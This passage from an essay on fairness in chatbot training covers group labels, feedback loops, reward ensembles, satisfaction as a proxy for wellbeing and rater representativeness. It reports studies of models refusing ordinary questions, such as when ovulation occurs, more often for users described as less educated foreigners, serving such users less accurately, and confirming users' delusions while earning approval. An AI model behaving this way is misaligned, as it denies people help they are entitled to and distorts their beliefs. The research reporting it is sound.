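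The political philosopher Nancy Fraser made a related argument about welfare in 1995. Aid targeted at the poor leaves the causes of poverty in place, so the state has to provide it repeatedly, and over time the recipients come to look deficient and insatiable, and eventually even privileged. Fraser thinks universal programmes avoid this. Young, in *Unruly Categories*, objects that the dilemmas Fraser finds in feminist and anti-racist politics come from her abstract framework rather than from real political strategy. Extra weight in a training objective is also much less visible than a welfare cheque. But if a company publishes these weights so that people can dispute them, users outside the favoured groups may well resent them.

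### How an AI system could entrench a category

A label may also create some of the differences that seem to justify it. In a chatbot, this could happen in four steps:

1. The developer labels an account, and the model gives people with that label a certain style of answer.
2. They react to those answers, and the developer records their reactions.
3. The developer trains the next model on the reactions.
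4. The label now seems to predict what people want more accurately, so the next model relies on it more.

The label can gain predictive power even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose 60 of 100 people with some label prefer plain answers and 40 prefer detailed ones, but the model gives all of them plain answers. The 60 approve, and so do 20 of the other 40. The developer has 80 approvals of plain answers and no reactions to detailed ones. If the developer treats approval as preference, 80% of the group will seem to prefer plain answers, although only 60% do.

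People may also come to prefer the style they are given. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer plain answers, and the model gives everyone in the first group plain answers and everyone in the second detailed ones. In each round of training, a tenth of the people who dislike their group's style come to prefer it. After five rounds, 76% of the first group and 24% of the second prefer plain answers, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 53. The group label now predicts tastes better, but the model has caused more than half of the gap.

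Andrus and Villeneuve describe a psychological route to the same result, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the "looping effect". People who learn how others categorize them start to interpret their own behaviour through the category, which influences what they do next. Andrus and Villeneuve consider the risk small when a company uses labels only to check for unequal outcomes, but are more concerned about services such as YouTube and TikTok, which tailor content to what users reveal about themselves.

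The evidence for this loop is weak. Andrus and Villeneuve argue for the looping effect but don't measure it in an AI system, and the figures above are only illustrations. Hashimoto and colleagues show in a simulation that feedback can magnify a small initial difference. But badly served users in that simulation left the service, while this loop requires them to stay and change, or seem to change. The possibility of such a loop is a reason to run tests, but the harm has not been established.

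The risk also varies between methods. MaxMin-RLHF gives everyone the same chatbot, so its groups can't determine which answers a particular user sees. The method of Ramesh and colleagues puts the group's name in the prompt, so a user's group can affect the answers they see. GLHF, the method of Brodkey and colleagues, also uses people's groups to choose answers, but in training it shows each person a second answer picked at random. This guards against mistaking approval for preference, but not against changes in people's tastes. To detect such changes, a developer could ignore the labels for a random sample of users and check whether the groups' tastes drift apart more slowly in that sample. Predicted labels might strengthen the loop, because the developer predicts them from conversations that the model's answers also influence.

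### Detecting segregation without racial categories

Benthall and Haynes describe a similar cycle in society as a whole. Institutions assign people to racial categories and then separate them in housing, schools and jobs. The groups have unequal opportunities, and their unequal outcomes then seem to confirm the categories. System designers who ignore race therefore build systems that reproduce the inequality in the data, while those who use it reinforce the categories.

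To avoid using racial labels, Benthall and Haynes propose an algorithm that would look for segregation directly, in maps of where people live and in their social networks. The developer would then apply fairness methods to the segregated groups the algorithm found. This resembles the search for latent groups in preference data, but where people live and whom they know are probably much more closely related to disadvantage than whether they like short answers.

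*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) calls it "a grave error" to replace racial categories with groups inferred in this way, because this avoids the problem of measuring race. The objection is a good one when the aim is to detect discrimination. A landlord who turns away Black tenants acts on race as people ordinarily understand it, and a cluster based on addresses might miss some of those tenants. The objection is weaker when the aim is to help people in segregated areas, whatever their race.

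### A minimum standard for everyone

Anderson would instead guarantee all law-abiding citizens effective access to the social conditions of their freedom. They would claim this access as equals, so they wouldn't have to prove that they are inferior to anyone.

An AI developer could set a minimum standard for answers, such as requiring a chatbot to answer questions about tenants' rights correctly 95% of the time in every language it supports, in both formal and informal writing. This standard applies to prompts, so the developer can check it without knowing anything about the users. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a minimum welfare level, which applies to people, but their method uses only people's choices to identify who would fall below it.

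Both kinds of minimum give priority only to people the model would otherwise serve badly, so a poor user whose answers are already adequate gains nothing. A universal standard can also use a limited budget inefficiently. If a developer spreads extra effort evenly over all users, the worst-off fifth get 20% of it, compared with 44% under the predictor in the earlier example that explained a quarter of the variation in wellbeing. But that predictor misses more than half of the worst-off fifth, while a universal standard covers them all. Just as screening more people often helps more than predicting better, covering everyone may be better when extending an improvement to more users takes few extra resources, as it does for many software improvements.

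Fraser's universal programmes come with steeply progressive taxes, so they still require the state to find out who is rich. The well-off have less reason than the poor to feel ashamed of being identified. A company could similarly charge business customers more and use the money to fund free access.

### Settings that users choose

Users can also say what they want from a chatbot without saying who they are. A menu could offer short or detailed answers, simpler vocabulary, or text that works well with a screen reader. A dyslexic student and a tired executive could choose the same setting without explaining why. People can change a setting when it stops suiting them, which removes much of the worry about fixed categories.

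Some settings still reveal a trait, since most people who need screen-reader text have impaired vision. Settings also help only the people who find them, and those with little time or confidence may be the most likely to keep the default. Most importantly, settings don't give anyone priority. If the chatbot is poor at simple explanations, choosing "simple" won't make it better at them, and a developer who averages over all users may have little reason to improve them.

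### Self-selection in Indonesia

A developer can offer extra help and let people decide whether to ask for it. Welfare programmes have long tried to make such offers unattractive to the rich, for example by requiring manual labour or handing out low-quality food. These conditions also place a heavy burden on the poor.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) tested a much lighter condition in 400 Indonesian villages. The cash programme paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. Officials used an asset test of about 30 questions to decide who was eligible. In half the villages, they listed potentially poor households, visited them to give the test and enrolled those that passed. In the other half, households had to travel to a registration site and queue to take the test, which cost them an average of about $1.70 in time and money. Officials then made home visits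 to check most of the applicants who passed.

In the villages where people had to apply, beneficiaries' average consumption per person was 21% lower than in the villages with automatic screening, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money. With the same budget, the application process would reduce the poverty gap, which measures how far people fall below the poverty line, by 29% to 41% more than automatic screening. This estimate includes the costs of applying.

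The researchers' model suggests that better-off households stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test. A household with median consumption had only a 3.6% chance of getting the money if it applied. Moving the registration site further away reduced applications, but from rich and poor households alike. Applicants were also poorer than their possessions would predict, so the decision to apply revealed some poverty that the asset test couldn't detect.

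However, self-selection only partly separated the very poor from other households. About 38% of all households applied, compared with about 60% of the very poor. If the very poor were 5% of households, roughly the share the programme aimed to reach, they made up about 8% of applicants. The asset test did most of the remaining sorting, and about nine in ten applicants got nothing. Around 40% of the very poor never applied, but the process still reached more of the very poor than automatic screening did.

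A chatbot company that offered scarce help, such as free sessions with a human debt adviser, could give priority to badly-off people in this way. But it would probably need a test that well-off people expected to fail, which would bring back the intrusive questions Wolff objects to. The company could do without a test if the help were of little use to well-off people. Few of them want guidance on appealing a refused housing benefit claim, for example, so the company could improve that guidance and offer it to everybody.

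### Reward models that disagree

The remaining alternative preserves disagreement between raters without identifying them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models and gives each one a weight. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, then reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher than B. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this holds for every pair of answers. The developer needs several raters' votes on each comparison, but not their names, their group labels, or a record of which votes came from the same person.

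Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even in simple cases, so the researchers built an approximate one. They fit one reward model to the vote shares, trained the next on the remaining error, readjusted all the weights and repeated the process. They tested this on four datasets, three with human raters. Ensembles of only two to four models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward model that selects one answer per prompt could, even if it always picked the majority's choice. The gains mostly levelled off at around six models.

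After training a separate chatbot on each reward model in the ensemble, the developer can pick a chatbot at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. A person whose tastes only 5% of raters share would then get an answer from a chatbot that suits her about one time in twenty. When there are only two possible answers, this is equivalent to following a randomly chosen rater, and so is pooled RLHF under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues. Users with unusual tastes gain more if they can see answers from all the chatbots or choose the one they like.

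Pairwise calibration represents people in proportion to their numbers, so it gives no priority to the worst-off. It may not even protect a small minority. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree sharply with most raters without losing much calibration. This helps exclude extreme views, but suppose 5% of raters always want the opposite of what everyone else wants. Removing their reward model takes away all their influence, yet it changes each predicted vote share by only 0.05, which adds just 0.0025 to the average squared error.

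### Gaps that nobody records

People who defend group labels reply that a developer who doesn't record groups can't see when one group is doing badly. Suppose a chatbot answers 60% of questions correctly for a group that makes up 5% of users, and 90% for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%. If an update cuts the group's accuracy to 50%, overall accuracy falls only to 88%, a drop the developer could easily overlook.

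Andrus and Villeneuve accept much of this. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for Covid-19 symptoms, but state and local records often left it out, so the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino people stayed largely hidden until the data improved. Andrus and Villeneuve also note that automated systems that ignore race have often discriminated as much as the human decisions they replaced.

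The reply supports collecting labels to measure how well the model serves each group, and this can be done without using them to decide what anyone is served. A developer could ask a sample of volunteers about their lives, have an independent trust hold the answers, and receive only group averages. The entrenchment loop couldn't start, because the labels would never reach the model. If one group were served less well, the developer could then improve the model for everyone, for example by training it on more text in a dialect it handles badly.

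This wouldn't resolve every objection, because somebody still has to choose the categories, and volunteers may differ from people who refuse. For people whose safety depends on staying unidentified, even a small sample may be too risky. Tomasev and colleagues recommend involving queer communities in research on how technology affects them. Interviews through organisations that these people already trust could reveal serious problems without creating a list of names, but they would be much less useful for estimating how common those problems are.

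## Whether the users a model serves worst are the people worst off

A developer already has plenty of evidence about how users feel about a chatbot, such as ratings, complaints and cancelled subscriptions. If the people a model serves worst were also the people worst off in life, and if they gave it low ratings, the developer could use this evidence to find them without asking about income or guessing at it. If the two groups are mostly different people, a worst-group objective based on ratings may give the most priority to users who are demanding but fortunate.

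To be useful, ratings must match wellbeing closely, though not perfectly. Suppose satisfaction and wellbeing both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used for public agencies, the least satisfied fifth of users would include 33% of the worst-off fifth, compared with 20% if satisfaction and wellbeing were unrelated. A correlation of 0.7 would raise this only to 56%.

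### Four users

Each of the four invented users in this table comes last on one measure.

| User | Wellbeing (0–10) | Average wellbeing of the user's group | Satisfaction with the chatbot (0–10) | Correct answers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 2 | 6 | 8 | 85% |
| Emil | 6 | 4 | 7 | 85% |
| Helen | 9 | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| Tomas | 5 | 6 | 9 | 60% |

Rosa has a painful illness, but most people in her group are well off, and she is grateful for any help. Emil is a fairly prosperous member of a poor group. Helen is a successful lawyer who expects flawless drafts. Tomas writes in his second language and often gets wrong answers, but he doesn't notice the mistakes.

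A maximin objective would favour Rosa if it used wellbeing, Emil if it used group labels and Helen if it used satisfaction. A developer who checked the answers would put Tomas first. Satisfaction can therefore fail to identify the worst-off users, either because it doesn't show who gets bad answers or because the people who get bad answers aren't badly off.

### Worse answers for less educated users

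Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models the same multiple-choice questions with different descriptions of the user. They used 1,000 science exam questions from a benchmark called SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In one experiment, the descriptions differed only in country and education. The models answered these percentages of the science questions correctly:

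| Description of the user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated American | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Less educated American | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell 26 points when the user was described as a less educated Iranian, far more than for either trait alone. GPT-4's barely changed. Llama did badly with any user description, and almost as badly for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so its errors don't depend on how disadvantaged the user is. In the main experiment, however, all three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native English speakers.

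Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It declined to tell one of them when ovulation usually occurs, though it told everyone else. But it refused less educated Americans only 3.0% of the time, so less education alone didn't raise refusals.

The descriptions were crude. In one, Alexei comes from a small Russian village, fishes, mends old cars and writes in broken English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these caricatures may exaggerate the results, and that people don't usually introduce themselves before asking a question. The experiment shows that a model can treat people worse when a description suggests they are disadvantaged, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

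### Tests of newer models

Bad English can lower the quality of an answer even when the user gives no personal details. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took writing requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots and had a language model translate them into English of varying fluency. They scored the answers of 34 open-weight models. For each one-point drop in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, answer quality fell by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Using a model ten times larger raised quality by about 0.21 points, so a few weaknesses in a prompt could cancel out that gain.

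The largest effects came from spelling and punctuation and from how fully the prompt developed its ideas. An undeveloped prompt may give the model less information, though a second comparison, which matched requests by meaning, gave broadly similar results. Another language model assigned the scores, and its judgments correlated at 0.55 with those of human readers. Fluency in English is also only loosely related to wellbeing; for example, a surgeon in Shanghai may write worse English than an unemployed man in Ohio.

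In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of income directly by asking four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 20B, to explain science and mathematics problems to students with invented profiles. All four gave simpler explanations to low-income students. Across all the traits in the profiles, the gap between the most privileged and most marginalised students reached 2.55 school grades. At India's elite engineering institutes, students with low incomes or from oppressed castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than those given to their privileged peers.

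These grades come from readability formulas, and a simpler explanation can be better. But the students were working on the same problems, so the models had no good reason to simplify their explanations based on income. The models could adjust to income only because the prompt stated it, so labels collected to help disadvantaged people could also lead models to serve them worse.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found a similar problem with ethnicity. They tested two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, on prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American English instead, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to the reference text but more negative in tone. Whether the models served Black users worse therefore depended on how the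 users signalled their identity and on what the researchers measured.

Refusals have become a poor sign of who is badly served. In *HealMed* (2026), which put 400 open-ended medical questions to models in each of nine languages, GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and none in English. But GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% overall, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which used neutral prompts about demographic groups, GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili, so a developer who counted refusals would conclude that English speakers were served worse.

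The strongest evidence against a large overlap comes from real conversations. For *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took conversations from people who had reported their own education, ethnicity and other traits. They added questions about pay, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared three models' answers across groups. On average, the groups that differed most got different answers to fewer than one question in 50, and never to more than two. Recommended salaries differed by at most $883 between groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's traits did.

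The models may have treated groups alike because they couldn't tell them apart. When the researchers asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess people's education, it did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common level. It did better at recognising how well people knew English. An assistant that remembers months of conversations would have more information about its users. The study compared what the models advised but didn't assess whether the advice was correct or clear, so it doesn't contradict the finding that clumsy prompts get worse answers.

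Together, these tests suggest that models serve some disadvantaged people worse when those people write less fluent English or when the prompt states who they are. But differences between individuals within a group may be much larger than differences between groups. Most of the tests also used invented users, who have no wellbeing to compare with the service they got.

### Bad answers that people like

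People who get bad answers may not complain. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults at a workplace in Bangalore conversations with two chatbots about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. One chatbot followed medical guidelines, and the other recommended what local doctors often prescribe, such as antibiotics for the cold. Among participants with a degree, 64% preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28% among those who had left education by the end of school.

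If a developer trained on these choices and gave extra weight to less educated people, the chatbot would learn to recommend unnecessary drugs to them. The extra weight would harm them even though it went to the right people. The study also suggests a remedy. When the researchers added a sentence on why the usual treatment was unsuitable, 85% of a new group of 100 preferred the guideline advice, though less educated people were still less likely to.

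Other studies also found that satisfied users were not always well served. In *Mind the Style* (2026), frequent chatbot users were less likely to complete the task but more satisfied with the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

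The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describe a deeper version of this problem, known as adaptive preferences. People who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want only what they can get, so they may report being satisfied with very little. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, soon after the Bengal famine, in which widows reported poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were a badly deprived group. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and didn't protest about this until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a wrong.

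A chatbot user who has only ever had clumsy answers in her own language may rate them four out of five. A richer user who also uses the chatbot in English knows how much better it can be, and may rate the same answers two. A developer relying on these ratings would then focus on the richer user.

Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as being healthy or taking part in public life, and not just by how satisfied they are. Critics reply that this lets experts overrule people about their own lives. This objection is strong when a user prefers a plain style that an expert thinks too simple, but much weaker when she has the facts wrong about, say, a treatment, because she presumably wants one that works. A developer can respect people's tastes in style while checking medical and legal answers independently.

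### Dissatisfied people who are well off

Helen's low ratings are an example of what philosophers call expensive tastes. In 1981, Ronald Dworkin imagined a man named Louis who has as much as everyone else but then deliberately cultivates refined tastes, so he needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied. If society aimed to make everybody equally satisfied, it would have to take money from people with simple tastes and give it to Louis. Dworkin thought this was unfair. Rawls likewise held that adults can take some responsibility for what they want.

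Maximin makes this problem worse because it ignores how much each person would gain. A maximin rule applied to satisfaction would favour Helen until her satisfaction matched the next-lowest user's, even if the same effort would help Rosa far more.

Some people, though, are hard to satisfy because they have hard problems they didn't choose, rather than expensive tastes. Someone appealing against an eviction while ill and in debt needs a more complicated answer than someone planning a dinner, and may be less happy with what the chatbot writes. To tell these cases apart, a developer could compare how different people rate answers to the same question. If Helen gives low marks to answers that nearly everyone else likes, the cause is probably her standards, but if everyone asking about evictions gives low marks, the answers probably need work.

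Satisfaction with a chatbot also seems a weak guide to income. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, ChatGPT's free users rated it 3.72 on average and its paying users 3.87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A subscription is only a rough sign of being well off, since many employers pay for it, but a strong link between poverty and dissatisfaction would probably have produced a clearer gap.

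### People who give no ratings

*Beyond Benchmarks* also points out that unhappy users are more likely to have stopped using a product, so surveys of current users leave many of them out. Suppose 50 people rate a chatbot 3 out of 10 and another 50 rate it 8, for an average of 5.5. If 30 of the unhappy people leave, the average among those who remain rises to about 6.6, although the chatbot hasn't improved for anybody.

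Some of the worst-off people never use a chatbot. In *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), 13 of the 15 people who didn't use language models earned less than €50,000 a year, compared with 53% of those who did. Fifteen people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern is plausible, since using a chatbot requires a device, an internet connection and some confidence with technology.

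An objective that weights users can't favour somebody who isn't a user, however badly off she is. A developer might help her more by making the chatbot work over text messages or on old phones than by changing the training objective.

### Ratings that change from one day to the next

A single rating may not reflect a settled opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar material. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the answers, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people judged how harmful prompts were, 36% did. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Depending on which rating was used, she would look like one of the worst-served users or one of the best-served.

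In PluriHarms, people who rated inconsistently also tended to be more lenient, so averaging many ratings wouldn't remove most of such errors, as it would if they were random. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, with the small samples typical of RLHF, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering improves the trained model.

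Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. This eases the worry that a developer who drops inconsistent raters will mostly drop disadvantaged ones, though the study couldn't rule out small effects. It also means a developer can't use these traits to predict who will be inconsistent.

### Asking people how their lives are going

Since satisfaction with the chatbot is an uncertain guide, a developer could ask users about their wellbeing directly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice asked users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, six questions about life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Answers to the six questions agreed well with each other, with a reliability of 0.88 the first time and 0.89 the second, where 1 would mean no random error.

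Even a reliable survey of this kind will often put two similar people in the wrong order. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the reliability is 0.88. If one person scores a point lower than another, she is actually better off about one time in six. This matters little for most purposes because the two are close, but maximin's choice can depend on such small differences, as in the case of Darsh's headaches.

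People also use scales differently, and a reliability figure can't detect this, because someone who avoids extreme answers will avoid them on all six questions and still answer consistently. Survey researchers sometimes deal with this by asking everyone to rate the life of the same fictional person. Suppose Maya rates her own life 6 and the fictional life 8, while Tom rates his own 5 and the fictional one 4. Tom has the lower score, but he thinks he is better off than the fictional person, while Maya thinks she is worse off.

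This correction works only if people judge the fictional life by the same standard as their own. It also can't undo adaptation, because a woman who has truly become content with very little is using the scale correctly when she gives her life an 8. Her answers to questions about specific facts, such as whether she skipped meals last month, depend less on what she has learned to expect.

The timing of a survey also matters, because people asked about their lives as a whole can still give gloomy answers after a bad week. If half of the variation between people's scores is temporary, someone who scores 4 points below average today will, on average, score only 2 points below it much later. Averaging two surveys taken far apart raises the lasting share of the variation from half to two thirds. Even this average doesn't measure lifetime wellbeing, which also depends on the years before and after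 the surveys. A student with little money but good prospects, for example, may be badly off this year but very well off over her life.

### Estimating distress from conversations

Few users will answer repeated surveys, so a developer might try to estimate wellbeing from what people write. Sharma and colleagues used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the user was vulnerable, on a four-point scale from none to severe. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which includes acute crises and threats to the user's safety.

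The researchers' classifiers came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so it would pass the test for about 299 of every 300 ordinary conversations. The researchers may have used a test set with more severe cases, where a high score would be harder to get, but the figure still doesn't show how many people in crisis the classifiers find. An earlier screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of what the study was looking for.

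As with any proxy for a small group, most flags for severe vulnerability would be wrong even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of other conversations. That may be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot more careful or leads it to mention a helpline, but much less so if the flag determines whose preferences get extra weight in training.

The classifier also rates one conversation rather than how someone's life is going overall. It can miss a man who has been poor and lonely for years but only asks about spreadsheets, and it can flag a wealthy woman on the night her marriage ends. Parfit's distinction between urgent need and lasting disadvantage suggests that signs of distress can guide how a chatbot responds at the time, while surveys are a better basis for deciding whom the training objective should favour.

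A developer could also use surveys to find out whether the people served worst are the people worst off. It could ask 1,000 users about their lives, have experts check some of the answers each user received, and measure the correlation between how well off users are and how good their answers were. The correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.06, small enough to tell a weak link from a useful one. If the link were strong, the developer could look for bad answers and would have little need to examine people's circumstances.

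## Whether worse-off people are among the raters

A developer can know who is worst off without knowing what those people want from a chatbot. The developer can learn this from the training data only if some of them are raters.

Suppose poor users supply no ratings. Nearly all of them might prefer plain answers to detailed ones, or nearly all might prefer detailed answers. The developer's data look the same in both cases, so any given weighting rule will produce the same chatbot in both, and in one of them it will suit poor users badly. Raising the group's weight doesn't help, because the group has no ratings to weight. The developer can only assume that poor users resemble someone who did rate, and the data can't test this assumption.

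### Who rates

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compiles what AI laboratories had disclosed about the raters in five early studies, published between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI used 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 17 had a degree, and more than two fifths lived in the Philippines or Bangladesh. The 28 people who supplied most of Anthropic's feedback all lived in the United States, and the 533 raters that DeepMind described all lived in Britain. The comparison has no figures for income, and country is a poor substitute because a graduate in Dhaka may earn far less than a rater in Boston and still be well off by local standards.

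Those figures describe the people who shaped the early chatbots, not the current raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) still finds few representative datasets and attributes this to the cost of ratings and a heavy reliance on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

Public datasets include more information about their raters. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Kirk and colleagues recruited everyone through Prolific, which runs an online panel of paid participants. They matched their American and British samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and tried to balance the other regions of the world. Even so, nearly half of the participants lived in the United States or Britain, partly because about 70% of eligible Prolific members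 did. All 6,584 eligible members in Africa lived in South Africa. PRISM has 19 participants who were born in Nigeria, but none who lived there.

The conditions probably kept out many poor people within each country too. Participants had to speak fluent English, use a laptop or desktop computer, and spend about 70 minutes on the task, for £9 an hour. The survey asked about education and employment but not income. Only 43 participants hadn't finished secondary school, while 878 had a degree.

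Newer studies are larger but have similar gaps. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow of Prolific had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. They recruited by age, ethnicity and politics, but not by education or socioeconomic status. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues asked 550 raters what people should do in everyday dilemmas. Only about 7% of the ratings came from people who were neither American nor English. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, don't report who the raters were. Only 10 record anything like profession or income, so with most of these datasets a developer couldn't check whether poor people took part.

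Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly drew groups from the American sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than the models mixed groups picked. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white people picked models that suited non-white people worse but the whole population slightly better, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white groups.

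### What reweighting can repair

Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but supplies only 50 of 1,000 raters. The usual correction divides each group's share of users by its share of raters. Each member of the group then gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and everyone else gets 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, and statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

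(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (50 × 4² + 950 × 0.84²) ≈ 680

The weighted pool is therefore about as informative as 680 equally weighted raters. The table shows the standard errors of the developer's estimates of the share of people who prefer one answer to another, assuming opinion is evenly split.

| | Unweighted | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Group's share of the total weight | 5% | 20% |
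| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 680 |
| Standard error for all users | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Standard error for the group | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |

Reweighting removes the bias against the group in the overall estimate, provided that the group's 50 raters are typical members, and it reduces precision only slightly. But it doesn't improve the estimate of what the group itself wants. If 60% of the group prefers answer A, there is about a 6% chance that fewer than half of its 50 raters will pick it. Halving the standard error would take 200 raters. Asking the same 50 people for more comparisons would measure their preferences more precisely, but not those of the rest of the group.

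This matters most for a worst-group objective. If the objective gives the group all the weight, the effective sample size falls to 50, and each of the group's raters, including any careless one, counts for 2% of the total, 20 times as much as in pooled training. The group's 5% share of the data is also far below the roughly 20% that MaxMin-RLHF needed to treat two groups almost equally.

Raters with a particular combination of traits are even rarer. If half of the 50 raters are women, three in ten are over 55 and one in five is disabled, and these traits are unrelated, we would expect one or two disabled women over 55. Training with overlapping groups lets these women count towards several groups at once but doesn't add more of them. In PRISM, 43 people hadn't finished secondary school and 113 were unemployed and looking for work. If the two were unrelated, about three people would be in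 both categories.

Even a very large study has few participants in each group when it divides them by many traits. Petrova and colleagues' categories for country, age, ethnicity and politics produce 96 combinations, with an average of 244 participants each. Adding four levels of education, five income bands and a yes-or-no question about disability would produce 3,840 combinations, with an average of six participants each. Petrova and colleagues avoid estimating each combination separately by adding up the effects of a person's age, ethnicity and politics. This makes good use of the data, but like the sleep apnea model, it can't detect a pattern found only in a combination, such as a preference that only older Black people share.

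### Drawing raters by lottery

Citizens' assemblies have a similar problem, because the people who volunteer for them aren't typical of the public. Organisers often choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the assembly resemble the population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this on the 1,394 PRISM raters who had supplied usable comparisons. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, based on the US adult population. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

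Many panels can meet the quotas, so the lottery needs a rule for how often to pick each one. Sana and colleagues applied leximin to the raters' chances of selection, which first makes the smallest chance as large as possible. The average chance was about 10%, but people in scarce categories generally need a higher one. If the quotas called for 15 people who hadn't finished secondary school and the pool contained 43, their chances would average about 35%.

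The researchers used the lottery in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' choices, weighted equally. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone's choices but weights each rater by their chance of selection. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel objective equals the average of the Hard Panel objective over all the panels the lottery might draw.

They trained versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, and tested them against 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 test questions and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the principles. The results for the largest version, with eight billion parameters, were as follows:

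| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US census sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, without rater weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model beat it 52.0% of the time. The models ranked in the same order for two smaller versions of Llama.

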